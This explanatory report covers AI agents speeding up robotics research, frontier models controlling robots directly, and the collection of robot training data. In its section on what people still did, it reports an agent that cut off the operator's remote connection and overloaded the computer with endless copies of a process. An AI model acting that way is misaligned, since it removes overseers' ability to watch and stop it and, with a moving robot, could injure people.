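The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and the team without Claude ruled out the easiest one early because of wrong advice online. It was still stuck at lunch. The organizers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured difference may understate how much Claude helped.

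The team without Claude was faster at writing a driving program and at tracking the robot's position, partly because the team with Claude tried more things. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, and its driving program had live video, while the other team's had only occasional still images. On position tracking, the team with Claude had a nearly finished solution whose coordinates were flipped, but it tried a different approach before coming back to fix it.

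The twofold speed-up is a rough estimate because it comes from only two teams on one day. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow most people.

Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, had failed to connect to the robot when it tried the tasks alone. The table shows the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

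| Who did the work | Total time | Time relative to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 37.7 times |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 18.9 times |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1 |

Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as much as the team with Claude wrote, and much of it worked the first time. Its times were fairly consistent across the three trials.

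Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball back toward the start, but without enough control. After some practice, human participants could fetch it with a handheld controller, because they saw the ball drift and corrected for it. Neither team managed to write a program that did the same. A researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the task was possible with this hardware.

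The nearly 19-fold speed-up therefore applies to one part of robotics, getting a finished product connected and usable. The robot could already walk, so nobody had to train a policy for its legs. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software. That seems plausible, but it would take repeated attempts with a real ball, which are much harder to speed up than writing code.

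### Long research projects in simulation

Project Fetch took a day, and ENPIRE's experiments took hours. Two other studies let agents run longer research projects, though only in simulation.

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) used Claude to train a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds on a computer with four graphics processors. It read the logs, decided what to change and stopped runs that were going badly.

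The agent's most useful work was finding out why the simulator kept freezing. It tested several explanations, including that it was simulating too many robots at once, but using fewer only delayed the freezes. It then changed the terrain and traced the problem mainly to boxes and stair-like shapes. Removing them gave the first reliable long runs, though some later runs still froze. This was a sensible workaround, but it made the task easier because the robot no longer had to learn to climb stairs.

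The error in following a commanded speed fell from 0.38 in the third round to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two rounds brought no further improvement. The agent also did not mistake a higher total reward for better performance. One later run had a total reward of 174, compared with 153, but only because some parts of the reward carried more weight, and the robot followed commands less accurately.

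The study shows that an agent can keep a messy project going for a long time and do the tedious debugging that takes up much of a researcher's day. It has no human comparison, so it can't show whether the agent was faster or better than a researcher.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) reports less encouraging results from the AgenticRobotics system. A language model runs rounds of training and testing, and the system accepts a new policy only if it beats the old one by a wide enough margin. In the main project, agents tried to raise a small robot policy's average success rate on ten simulated tasks above 70%.

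In the third round of tests, a policy scored 63%, and no other policy beat it in the rest of the five days. Repeated tests of it then averaged 56.5%, so most of its apparent lead had been luck. According to Yu, if a laboratory tests 27 equally good policies 100 times each and picks the highest score, that score will be about 10 percentage points too high on average. An agent that can easily try many ideas will run into this problem more often than a person who tries a few.

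Yu also tested whether the system could choose well among eight checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. The system based its choice on five tasks, and Yu measured the results on five others.

| Way of choosing | Success on the other five tasks |
|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint, as a person might by default | 60.0% |
| Random search | 54.4% |
| AgenticRobotics, three versions | 50.0% to 53.9% |

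AgenticRobotics did worse than the rule of always taking the last checkpoint, which needs no tests. The checkpoints that did best on the first five tasks weren't the ones that did best on the others, so more testing barely helped. However, the rule works best when a policy is still improving at the end of training, as this one was. It would do worse if training had gone wrong near the end, and one training run isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

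The strictest version of AgenticRobotics almost never replaced a policy with one that wasn't really better, and the system could recover from crashes without losing or repeating recorded work. These properties let a person leave an experiment running overnight, but they don't make the system's choices better than the person's.

Even in simulation, testing an idea can cost far more than producing it. Li and colleagues give the example of Eurekaverse, in which a language model designs terrain for training simulated robots. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but also takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

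### What people still did

| Study | Work that people did |
|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Chose the tasks, recorded examples of success and failure, gave feedback on the checks and resets, and operated the fleet |
| SimEX | Supplied a photograph and description of the workspace, and reset the scene between real trials |
| SOP | Corrected the robots when they made mistakes |
| Learning from Fleet Experience | Gave the initial demonstrations and corrections, then labelled each attempt and reset the scene |
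| Project Fetch, first phase | Directed all the work, with or without Claude's help |
| Project Fetch, second phase | Plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task |
| Quadruped study | Chose the broad direction of each phase |
| AgenticRobotics | Set the goal, and stopped the main project when it hadn't reached its target |

Some of this work, such as resetting scenes by hand, grows with the number of trials. ENPIRE avoids this by having people help set up checks and resets once per task, which any number of identical robots can then use. But every new kind of task still needs this preparation, and ENPIRE's two-hour and 40-minute results don't include the time it takes. If preparation took 20 hours, for instance, cutting the agents' part from five hours to two would shorten the whole project by only 12%.

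Agents already write most of the code for these checks and resets, so preparation will probably get faster as models improve. Some tasks will remain hard to reset. A robot can pull a pin back out of a hole, but each trial of cooking an egg uses up the egg, so someone has to keep supplying more.

Human approval of commands is easier to give up, and ENPIRE's agents already run without it in a restricted workspace. But Li and colleagues describe a preliminary run in which an agent working on robot code cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the computer with endless copies of a process. A similar mistake with a moving robot arm could hurt someone.

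People also decided what each project was for. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey that found no independently verified case of robots improving themselves recursively, where each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

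## General-purpose AI models that control robots directly

The agents in ENPIRE and similar projects use robot time to produce a policy, which then runs without them. A frontier model can also control the robot directly, choosing movements from camera images much as a person would with a remote control. Nobody then has to train a policy for each task, and a new release of the model could improve every robot connected to it.

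### Robots as tools

The MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola set out the case for having general-purpose models control robots directly in *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), comparing it to the way language models already use calculators, web search and whole computers. Today a robot's intelligence mostly runs on the robot, in a model that engineers have adapted to its body, so every deployment is a separate project. A frontier model runs in a data center and isn't tuned to any particular body. The robot needs only software that sends its sensor readings to the model and passes commands back. A machine with no AI could therefore gain it through a software update, without new sensors, motors or processors.

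This argument is mainly about how fast ability spreads. Isola says that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also grants that slow models and internet connections cause long delays between commands, and that the approach may be too unreliable for work where mistakes are dangerous. He suspects these limits can be overcome. The internet connection could also let hackers control the robot.

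The argument works best for robots that already have cameras and versatile grippers. A software update can't add a gripper to a welding arm, and good software may be a small part of what robots still need. One roboticist quoted in ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* guessed in 2025 that solving the general robot brain would get the field only about 20% of the way to any real impact.

### What models could control by July 2026

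In October 2025, the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which language models steered a robot vacuum through parts of the household errand of delivering butter. The models chose where to go, and other software drove the wheels. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical settings did no better.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests for Anthropic, reported in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). They had twelve models from five companies control simulations of a robot dog, a humanoid, an arm and simpler systems such as a pendulum, and they also tried some models on a real robot dog. The methods of control ranged from setting the force of each motor to supervising a policy that could already do the task.

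| What the model did | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the force of each motor, step by step | Dog and humanoid | Claude Opus 4.6 kept the dog balanced but couldn't stand it up; no model stood the humanoid up |
| Wrote a program to set the motors | Dog and humanoid | Several models balanced the dog for nearly two seconds; no model stood the humanoid up |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in up to four hours | Dog and humanoid | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies; the humanoid still never stood up |
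| Chose each movement of the gripper | Arm | Models completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks |
| Sent speeds and turns to a trained walking policy | Dog | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |
| Accepted, edited or replaced the movements that a VLA proposed | Arm | Models did much better than with direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |

The arm tasks were kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. The models received images and force-sensor readings after each movement, but never the objects' coordinates. Newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, even when they didn't finish the task. The combined score on most of the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, so general models were improving at robot control well before any was good at it.

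MolmoAct, the vision-language-action model (VLA) in these tests, succeeded at 86% of the arm tasks by itself, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Adding a frontier model as supervisor lowered its success rate. Even Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, replaced proposed movements that would have worked. It did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which accepted more of MolmoAct's proposals unchanged.

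Berman and colleagues then made three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete at all. Several supervisors did better on these than the VLA alone, though only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them. With 36 trials per model, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a general model is useful when the robot already has most of the physical skill and the situation is new.

### The speed gap

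Balance requires constant correction. Suppose a humanoid is a stiff pole with its weight 0.7 metres above the floor. If it starts at rest with a small lean $\theta_0$, the lean after $t$ seconds is about

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height of the weight. A lean of one degree grows to about 20 degrees in one second.

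Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time would take a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the robot would fall before the first correction arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model worked out each command. Their direct-control scores for legged robots show what a much faster model might do, and a real robot controlled by these models would have done worse.

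The models were 200 to 400 times too slow. If their response times halved every year, closing the gap would take about eight years.

An arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over while it waits, so Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulation for the arm tests. Slow control mostly makes arm tasks take longer, although it can still ruin a task in which something rolls, pours or slips. Understanding Robots describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, compared with seven seconds for a specialized model. At those speeds, Opus 5 would need 20 hours to place about 170 blocks, and the specialized model would need 20 minutes.

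Developers usually get around the gap by having a slow planner direct a fast policy. In a 2022 version of this, Google's SayCan, a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and other software carried them out. In the navigation tests with the robot dog, the frontier model sent a speed and direction every so often, and a trained walking policy moved the joints. VLAs can serve as the fast policy for robot arms. Physical Intelligence's π0, a small VLA, takes only 73 milliseconds to generate a second of movement.

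A model can also write a program that reads the sensors and controls the motors, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model. Berman and colleagues found that models were much better at controlling the dog through programs than through individual motor commands. They paused the simulation for both methods, so the delay can't explain the difference. On a real robot, programs would probably have an even larger advantage.

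Putting a policy under the planner gives up some of the advantage of Isola's route, because someone still has to train the fast policy, usually for a particular body. A new frontier model would immediately improve how the robot plans, but a robot that couldn't turn a key would still need new data or practice to learn how. The arrangement helps most with tasks made of movements robots can already do.

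### Finding objects and keeping track of position

Besides the problem of speed, the models seem to have known what to do much more often than they knew exactly where things were. Berman and colleagues gave them several visual aids to see what was holding them back. With the robot arm, depth maps and outlines of objects made little difference, but a cursor helped a lot. The model could move it over the camera image to check which object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. With the robot dog, a compass reading of its heading helped every model.

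The trials on a real robot dog went wrong in similar ways. Opus 4.6 recognized a small trash can, judged that it was out of the way, and walked the dog into it. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog toward the reflection of a table in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. No model could guide the dog through one full loop of the office corridors, because the models misjudged turns and lost track of which corridor the robot was in.

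More reasoning had little effect on most of the scores and sometimes lowered them, perhaps because planning interfered with quick reactions.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two months after Anthropic's tests, and it was much better at moving robots directly. Some of the best evidence comes from Robocurve, a company that Jay Chooi and Aris Zhu founded in 2026 to run independent tests on real robots. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* reports that the company had already found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with real robot arms, sometimes better than the specialized MolmoAct2. Understanding Robots reports that the success rate for placing a block in a bowl then rose from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

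Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on simulated handling tasks without training it on any robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives the results:

| Controller | Success | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | $36.40 per successful task |
| Astra choosing actions directly | 66.3% | $1.96 per successful task, about 18.6 seconds per decision |
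| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a robot model | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5, a robot model | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

The best specialized model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia didn't run that model itself. The coding session raised Astra's success rate by 8.5 percentage points and made each success nearly 19 times as expensive.

Astra also briefly led the simulated part of the *RoboDojo* benchmark. That result depended on the choice of tasks, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains. Astra did very well on tasks that required some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and specialized models did better on those. If a few more of the 42 tasks had required precision,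 a different model might have led.

Two months later, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine newer models control a simulated Unitree G1, the same humanoid that no model had gotten to stand up in July (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). This time a separate controller kept the robot balanced, and the models wrote code to direct it. The models got five practice runs on each of ten tasks, then were tested on ten new scenes per task, keeping only their notes and code from practice.

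Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1. Every model used the same robot and balance controller, so these gains fit Isola's argument, at least in simulation.

The scores, which include partial credit, obscure how much better the models were at moving the robot around than at using its hands. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. This difference matters for AI's economic effects because, by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's figures, most physical work involves handling objects.

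Improving the connection between a model and a robot can help as much as improving the model. In another Robocurve test, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164.34. Robocurve then added tools that let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response between them. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes and at $12.72 each. Ten attempts is a small sample, but much of the delay was evidently avoidable without faster inference.

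OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, saying that general models such as Astra could be applied to robots directly. The company was also cutting costs at the time, so the decision may not have been based only on confidence in the technology. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon told reporters that robots would still need small models that run on board without a constant network connection. Specialized models are also becoming more general. In August 2026, the startups Generalist and Skild both showed models that could do a task after a single human demonstration.

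### How fast the ability is growing

The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, in the Spanish translation that Infobae published, says that by one indicator the ability of language models connected to robots doubles every two months. It doesn't name the indicator or say what it measures.

The nearest published figures are in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot models by combining their results on many benchmarks. Playground calculates the odds that the best model outscores π0, the leading model of October 2024, on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months over two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Neither figure matches The Economist's two months. Doubling every five months multiplies a quantity by about five in a year, doubling every two months by 64, and doubling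 every five weeks by more than a thousand.

The five-week figure is based on less than three months of data and depends heavily on two releases. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. A 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten, so this one multiplied them by about five. Doubling the odds also doesn't mean that a robot can do twice as many tasks. If the odds of beating π0 rise from 100:1 to 200:1, the chance of beating it rises from 99.0% to 99.5%.

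The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the next three months, which is a real acceleration. But in one RoboDojo test, the best language model still completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks for real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

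Playground estimates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. The savings come entirely from failing less often. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The slower projection seems too pessimistic after the recent jump, but one autumn is weak evidence that performance will keep doubling every five weeks for a year.

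Some of the recent gains in robot control may come from training models specifically for robots rather than from general progress in AI. Language models control robots partly by writing code, and models that score higher on coding tests usually rate higher on robots too. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 rates 190 above. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored far higher on coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points on robots. Playground believes that some laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robot use, although public results can't confirm it. If so, general progress in AI won't automatically improve robots at the recent pace, and the companies that build frontier models will need robot data as well. They could still spread the cost of collecting it over every robot that their models control.

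## Collecting the data robots learn from

A company needs recordings of physical tasks whether it trains a small robot policy or adapts a frontier model, and it has to arrange most of them itself. Developers of language models started with far more data. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good text are accessible, and the largest language models train on tens of trillions.

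### What video leaves out

Text already contains the words a language model learns to predict, but a video of someone slicing an onion contains none of the motor commands a robot policy has to learn. It shows the knife going down, but not how hard the person pressed. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* points out that a camera alone can't show when contact begins or how to adjust to it. A complete recording would synchronize images with forces, joint positions and motor commands, according to Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026). Even then, the forces in a human hand wouldn't directly give the right commands for a two-fingered gripper.

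Software can estimate where a person's wrists and fingers are in each video frame, and developers often train on those positions in place of robot commands, although the positions don't show how much force the person applied.

### How large the gap is

The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours. According to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours for its first model, π0.

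The largest collections now consist mostly of recordings of people. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a collection of 270,000 hours in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The startup's *GEN-1*, which introduced a new model in April 2026, reports over half a million hours. The base model was trained only on data from people wearing cheap recording devices. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video.

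These hours can be compared with text by estimating how long a person would take to read a language model's training data. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg puts this at 100,000 years, according to The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*. That is 876 million hours of nonstop reading, or roughly 17 trillion tokens at 240 words a minute. By this measure, the text amounts to about 900 times Dyna's million hours and about 88,000 times π0's 10,000 robot hours.

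The gap looks much smaller when measured in tokens, though token counts overstate how much information video contains because successive images are nearly identical. A robot's camera images can take up hundreds of tokens a second, according to Understanding AI. At 300 a second, a million hours comes to about a trillion tokens, perhaps a twentieth of what a large language model trains on. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. Arian Sadeghi of the data company Micro1 guessed "probably billions of hours" in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026).

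### Remote control and data factories

Teleoperation produces the data that fits a robot best, because it records commands that the same robot carried out. But it is expensive, since every hour of data needs a robot and an operator. According to an industry report cited by Tech Times, the full cost fell from about $340 an hour in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026. At that price, a million hours would cost $118 million.

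Some companies and governments have built sites for this work. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. People there remotely control robots in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. China also had 40 state-owned data collection centers by the end of 2025, according to Chen's *Take Ten-Thousand*.

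Large collection efforts can produce surprisingly little data. AgiBot's public dataset has 2,976 hours from 100 robots, or about 30 hours per robot. For DROID, another public dataset, 50 people collected 350 hours over 12 months, though recording in 564 different scenes probably took up much of the time.

Operators also work slowly, partly because they usually can't feel what the robot is touching. Ma and colleagues counted about 8,000 recorded movements in 100 hours of robot data, compared with 45,000 in 100 hours of human video. Chen reports that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motions.

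### Paying people to record themselves

Recording a person is cheaper than teleoperation because it doesn't require a robot. Micro1 pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film their chores with phones strapped to their heads, and they send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. One of its workers, a medical student in Nigeria, earns $15 an hour, about an eighth of the cost of teleoperation.

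However, the founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage was usable. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise kept 50,000 of 104,000 hours after removing clips with hidden hands, unreliable tracking or long pauses. If half the footage is usable, each usable hour costs about $30 before labelling, which is still a quarter of the price of teleoperation.

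Gloves and exoskeletons can capture more than a camera. Some force people to move as a robot would, which makes the recordings easier to transfer to robots, but the work can be tedious. Infobae (2026) describes a worker in Shanghai who spent whole days in an exoskeleton and a virtual-reality headset repeating basic household movements.

The San Francisco startup Asimov pays people to wear sensors at their ordinary jobs and sometimes covers their entire salary. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour visit is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because recording the same kitchen again is worth less than recording a new one. Tau Robotics, a rival, charges $60 an hour and brings a humanoid robot to do the cleaning.

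Privacy limits this kind of recording. DoorDash pays its couriers to film household tasks, but it left out states with stricter privacy laws, such as California and New York, according to Rzeczpospolita.

### Robots already at work

Robots that customers have bought could eventually supply more data than any of these methods, and they don't need to be fully autonomous first. 1X sells a home robot called Neo for $20,000, and company staff can take over remotely when the robot can't manage a chore. This creates new demonstrations while the customer gets the work done.

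The head of a Californian robotics company estimated that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains video, according to The Economist. If each robot recorded 10 hours a day for 300 days a year, the fleet would collect

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 300 = 30 \text{ million hours a year.}$$

People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025). That is 263 million hours a year, nearly nine times the fleet's total. Even if the robots recorded day and night, they would collect only 88 million hours, a third as much as YouTube. YouTube last gave the 500-hour figure in February 2023, according to Elite Content Marketer's *YouTube statistics*, so the real difference may be larger.

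The claim is wrong for raw hours. It could be right for useful hours, since most YouTube videos don't show hands doing a task. If one hour in ten did, YouTube would gain 26 million useful hours a year, slightly less than the fleet would record. But YouTube's existing videos would already take 280,000 years to watch, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026), or about 2.5 billion hours. The fleet would need about 80 years to record that many hours.

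Still, 30 million hours would be an enormous amount for robotics. The fleet would pass Dyna's million hours in 10 days. The main weakness of the data is repetition, because a robot that packs boxes all day mostly records that one task. Having people operate the whole fleet would also cost $3.5 billion a year at $118 an hour, so the robots would have to do useful work largely by themselves. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need a lot of data before they can do enough work to collect more.

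A larger fleet doesn't guarantee the best robots either. Tesla gathers data from its customers' cars, but Waymo, which doesn't, is far ahead in driverless taxis. Understanding AI attributes this to Waymo's years of trial and error on real roads, and predicts human demonstrations will similarly take robots only to a certain level.

### Simulation and the "blind gymnast"

Simulation is the fastest and cheapest source of practice. The robot maker Figure taught its humanoid to walk by having a simulated copy try millions of times, which produced years of practice in a few hours. Skild trained a policy in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the policy could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

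Handling objects is much harder to learn this way, partly because a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only success didn't work, and rewarding partial progress took 50 hours of training. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned in about six hours.

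The other reason is contact. To hold a bottle between two fingers, a robot has to press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $mg$ is the bottle's weight and $\mu$ measures the friction between finger and bottle. For a half-kilogram bottle, this is about 3 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.8, but about 8 newtons if water lowers $\mu$ to 0.3. A policy that learned to press with 4 newtons in a dry simulation would drop every wet bottle. Cloth and food are harder still, because they change shape as the robot grips them.

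This is why robots learned acrobatics before housework. A backflip depends mainly on a hard, flat floor and on the robot's own weight, joints and motors, which its manufacturer knows well. The robot can practise the movement in simulation and then perform it while barely sensing its surroundings. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, because an unexpected kerb or a small child can make the robot crash. Even stairs are difficult for many humanoids, according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025).

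Varying friction and other quantities at random during training helps. OpenAI did this when it taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. But a grip firm enough for the slipperiest bottle would crush a paper cup, so the robot still has to work out what it is holding.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took random variation much further, generating 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different environments. A real robot using the resulting policy could put an apple on a plate. The researchers didn't try cloth, food, liquids or putting pegs into holes, which they said remained open problems. Pathak is more optimistic that skills learned in simulation will carry over to the real world if the simulation is varied enough, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were not.

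World models avoid some of these problems because they can learn from recordings how a wet sponge behaves, and developers can then generate many variations of a scene. Wayve and Waymo already train self-driving cars this way for very unusual situations. However, world models are less reliable in situations outside their training data, so developers first need a few recordings of real wet sponges.

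### Whether more data makes robots better

Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model, according to Epoch AI. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on broad data, before a developer adapts the model to one robot and its tasks. Several studies have tested whether pretraining on more video of people improves robots. Researchers pretrain the same model on different amounts of video, adapt each version with the same robot demonstrations, and compare the results.

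The largest controlled comparisons are *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five tasks on a real robot with human-like hands, and *Open-HumanWAM*, which used 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared ways of labelling the video on three real tasks.

| Study | Hours of human video | Measure | Least video | Most video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion, with partial credit | 30% | 71% |
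| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 | Success with new lighting, clutter, backgrounds and table heights | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, hand positions as labels | 1,000 to 5,000 | Success | 58% | 55% |
| *LAPT-Scale*, labels that a model learned | 1,000 to 5,000 | Success | 63% | 85% |

Zheng and colleagues found that each doubling of the data lowered the model's error at predicting hand movements by the same amount:

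$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

They define $D$ as hours of video, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is probably in thousands of hours. The fit is almost perfect over the range they tested, and versions with lower error also did better on the robot. *IronMind* (2026) found a similar trend in prediction error between 250 and 10,000 hours.

In *Open-HumanWAM*, success under changed conditions improved predictably but slowly, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, going from 43% to 90% would take tens of billions of hours of video. Better training methods were a much more efficient way to improve. With wrist cameras and longer training on the same robot demonstrations, the model pretrained on 50,000 hours of video reached 69%. A related model that was also pretrained on robot data and given pictures of the goal reached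 85%.

The *LAPT-Scale* results are less regular. With hand positions as labels, success rose to 75% at 3,000 hours of video and then fell to 55% at 5,000. The whole drop came from one task, which went from 100% to 40%, so it is weak evidence that more video lowers success. It does suggest that the choice of labels matters, and the better labels came from a model that learned to infer actions from the video.

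How much a model gains from extra data also depends on its size. Generalist AI found that its models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

Variety seems to matter at least as much as hours. Ma and colleagues made two series of datasets that both ended in the same 5,000-hour collection. In one, even the 100-hour dataset covered all 2,288 tasks. In the other, the 100-hour dataset covered only 62 tasks, and the number of tasks grew with the hours. Performance rose more steeply in the second series, and both ended at the same point, so the small datasets with few tasks did worse than equally small ones with many. This supports Asimov's decision to pay more for new homes than for repeat visits.

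### How far human video can replace robot data

In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then adapted both with the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks that neither had practised, the model trained on human video had a 20% lower error at predicting robot movements. More robot data hardly helped on these tasks. (The study also reports 90% success on a real robot with unfamiliar objects, against 0%, but the 0% is for a model without either kind of pretraining.)

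*Open-HumanWAM*, largely by the same group, repeated the comparison using success rates in simulation. With 100 hours of data, robot data was slightly better when conditions changed. With 500 hours or more, human video was better. Under the hardest conditions, 1,000 hours of human video gave 25.9% success, against 22.4% for 5,000 hours of robot data. That much human video would cost about $30,000 at $30 an hour, and the robot data about $590,000 at $118 an hour. The robot data came mostly from a few laboratories and data factories, though, so data from teleoperation in thousands of different homes might do better.

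Human video also reduces the number of robot demonstrations needed for each task. Models pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better in unfamiliar scenes after 5 demonstrations per task than models without it did after 50. Zheng and colleagues used 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data to adapt what a model had learned from human movement to a robot. Their robot then folded a shirt with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, but managed only 55% at unscrewing water bottles.

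The best commercial results also needed little robot data. GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each. The previous model averaged 64%, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. Part of the increase from 64% to 99% came from better algorithms and more computing power, so it doesn't measure the value of data alone.

None of these results removes the need for robot data. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real tasks without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. The gain is worthwhile, but the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time. The roboticist Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that no amount of spending on training will make today's humanoids dexterous. This looks too pessimistic for many household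 tasks, given what robots have already learned with cameras alone, but it is more plausible for work that depends on touch, such as finding a loose thread inside a machine.

### What AI tools can multiply

AI tools can get much more out of existing recordings. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video. Under the hardest conditions, the model trained only to predict the video succeeded about 3% of the time, while the one also trained to predict hand movements for about half of the video reached 20%. In another test, converting hand positions from four sources to the same coordinates raised success from 18% to 26%. By the study's trend, the same gain would otherwise take about six or seven times more video.

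| Source | What AI tools can multiply | What still takes people, robots or time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing video | Finding useful clips, estimating hand positions, describing actions | Filming tasks that few people upload |
| Paid recording | Checking and labelling footage | A person's time for every hour recorded |
| Teleoperation | Judging attempts and choosing what to record next | A robot and an operator for every hour |
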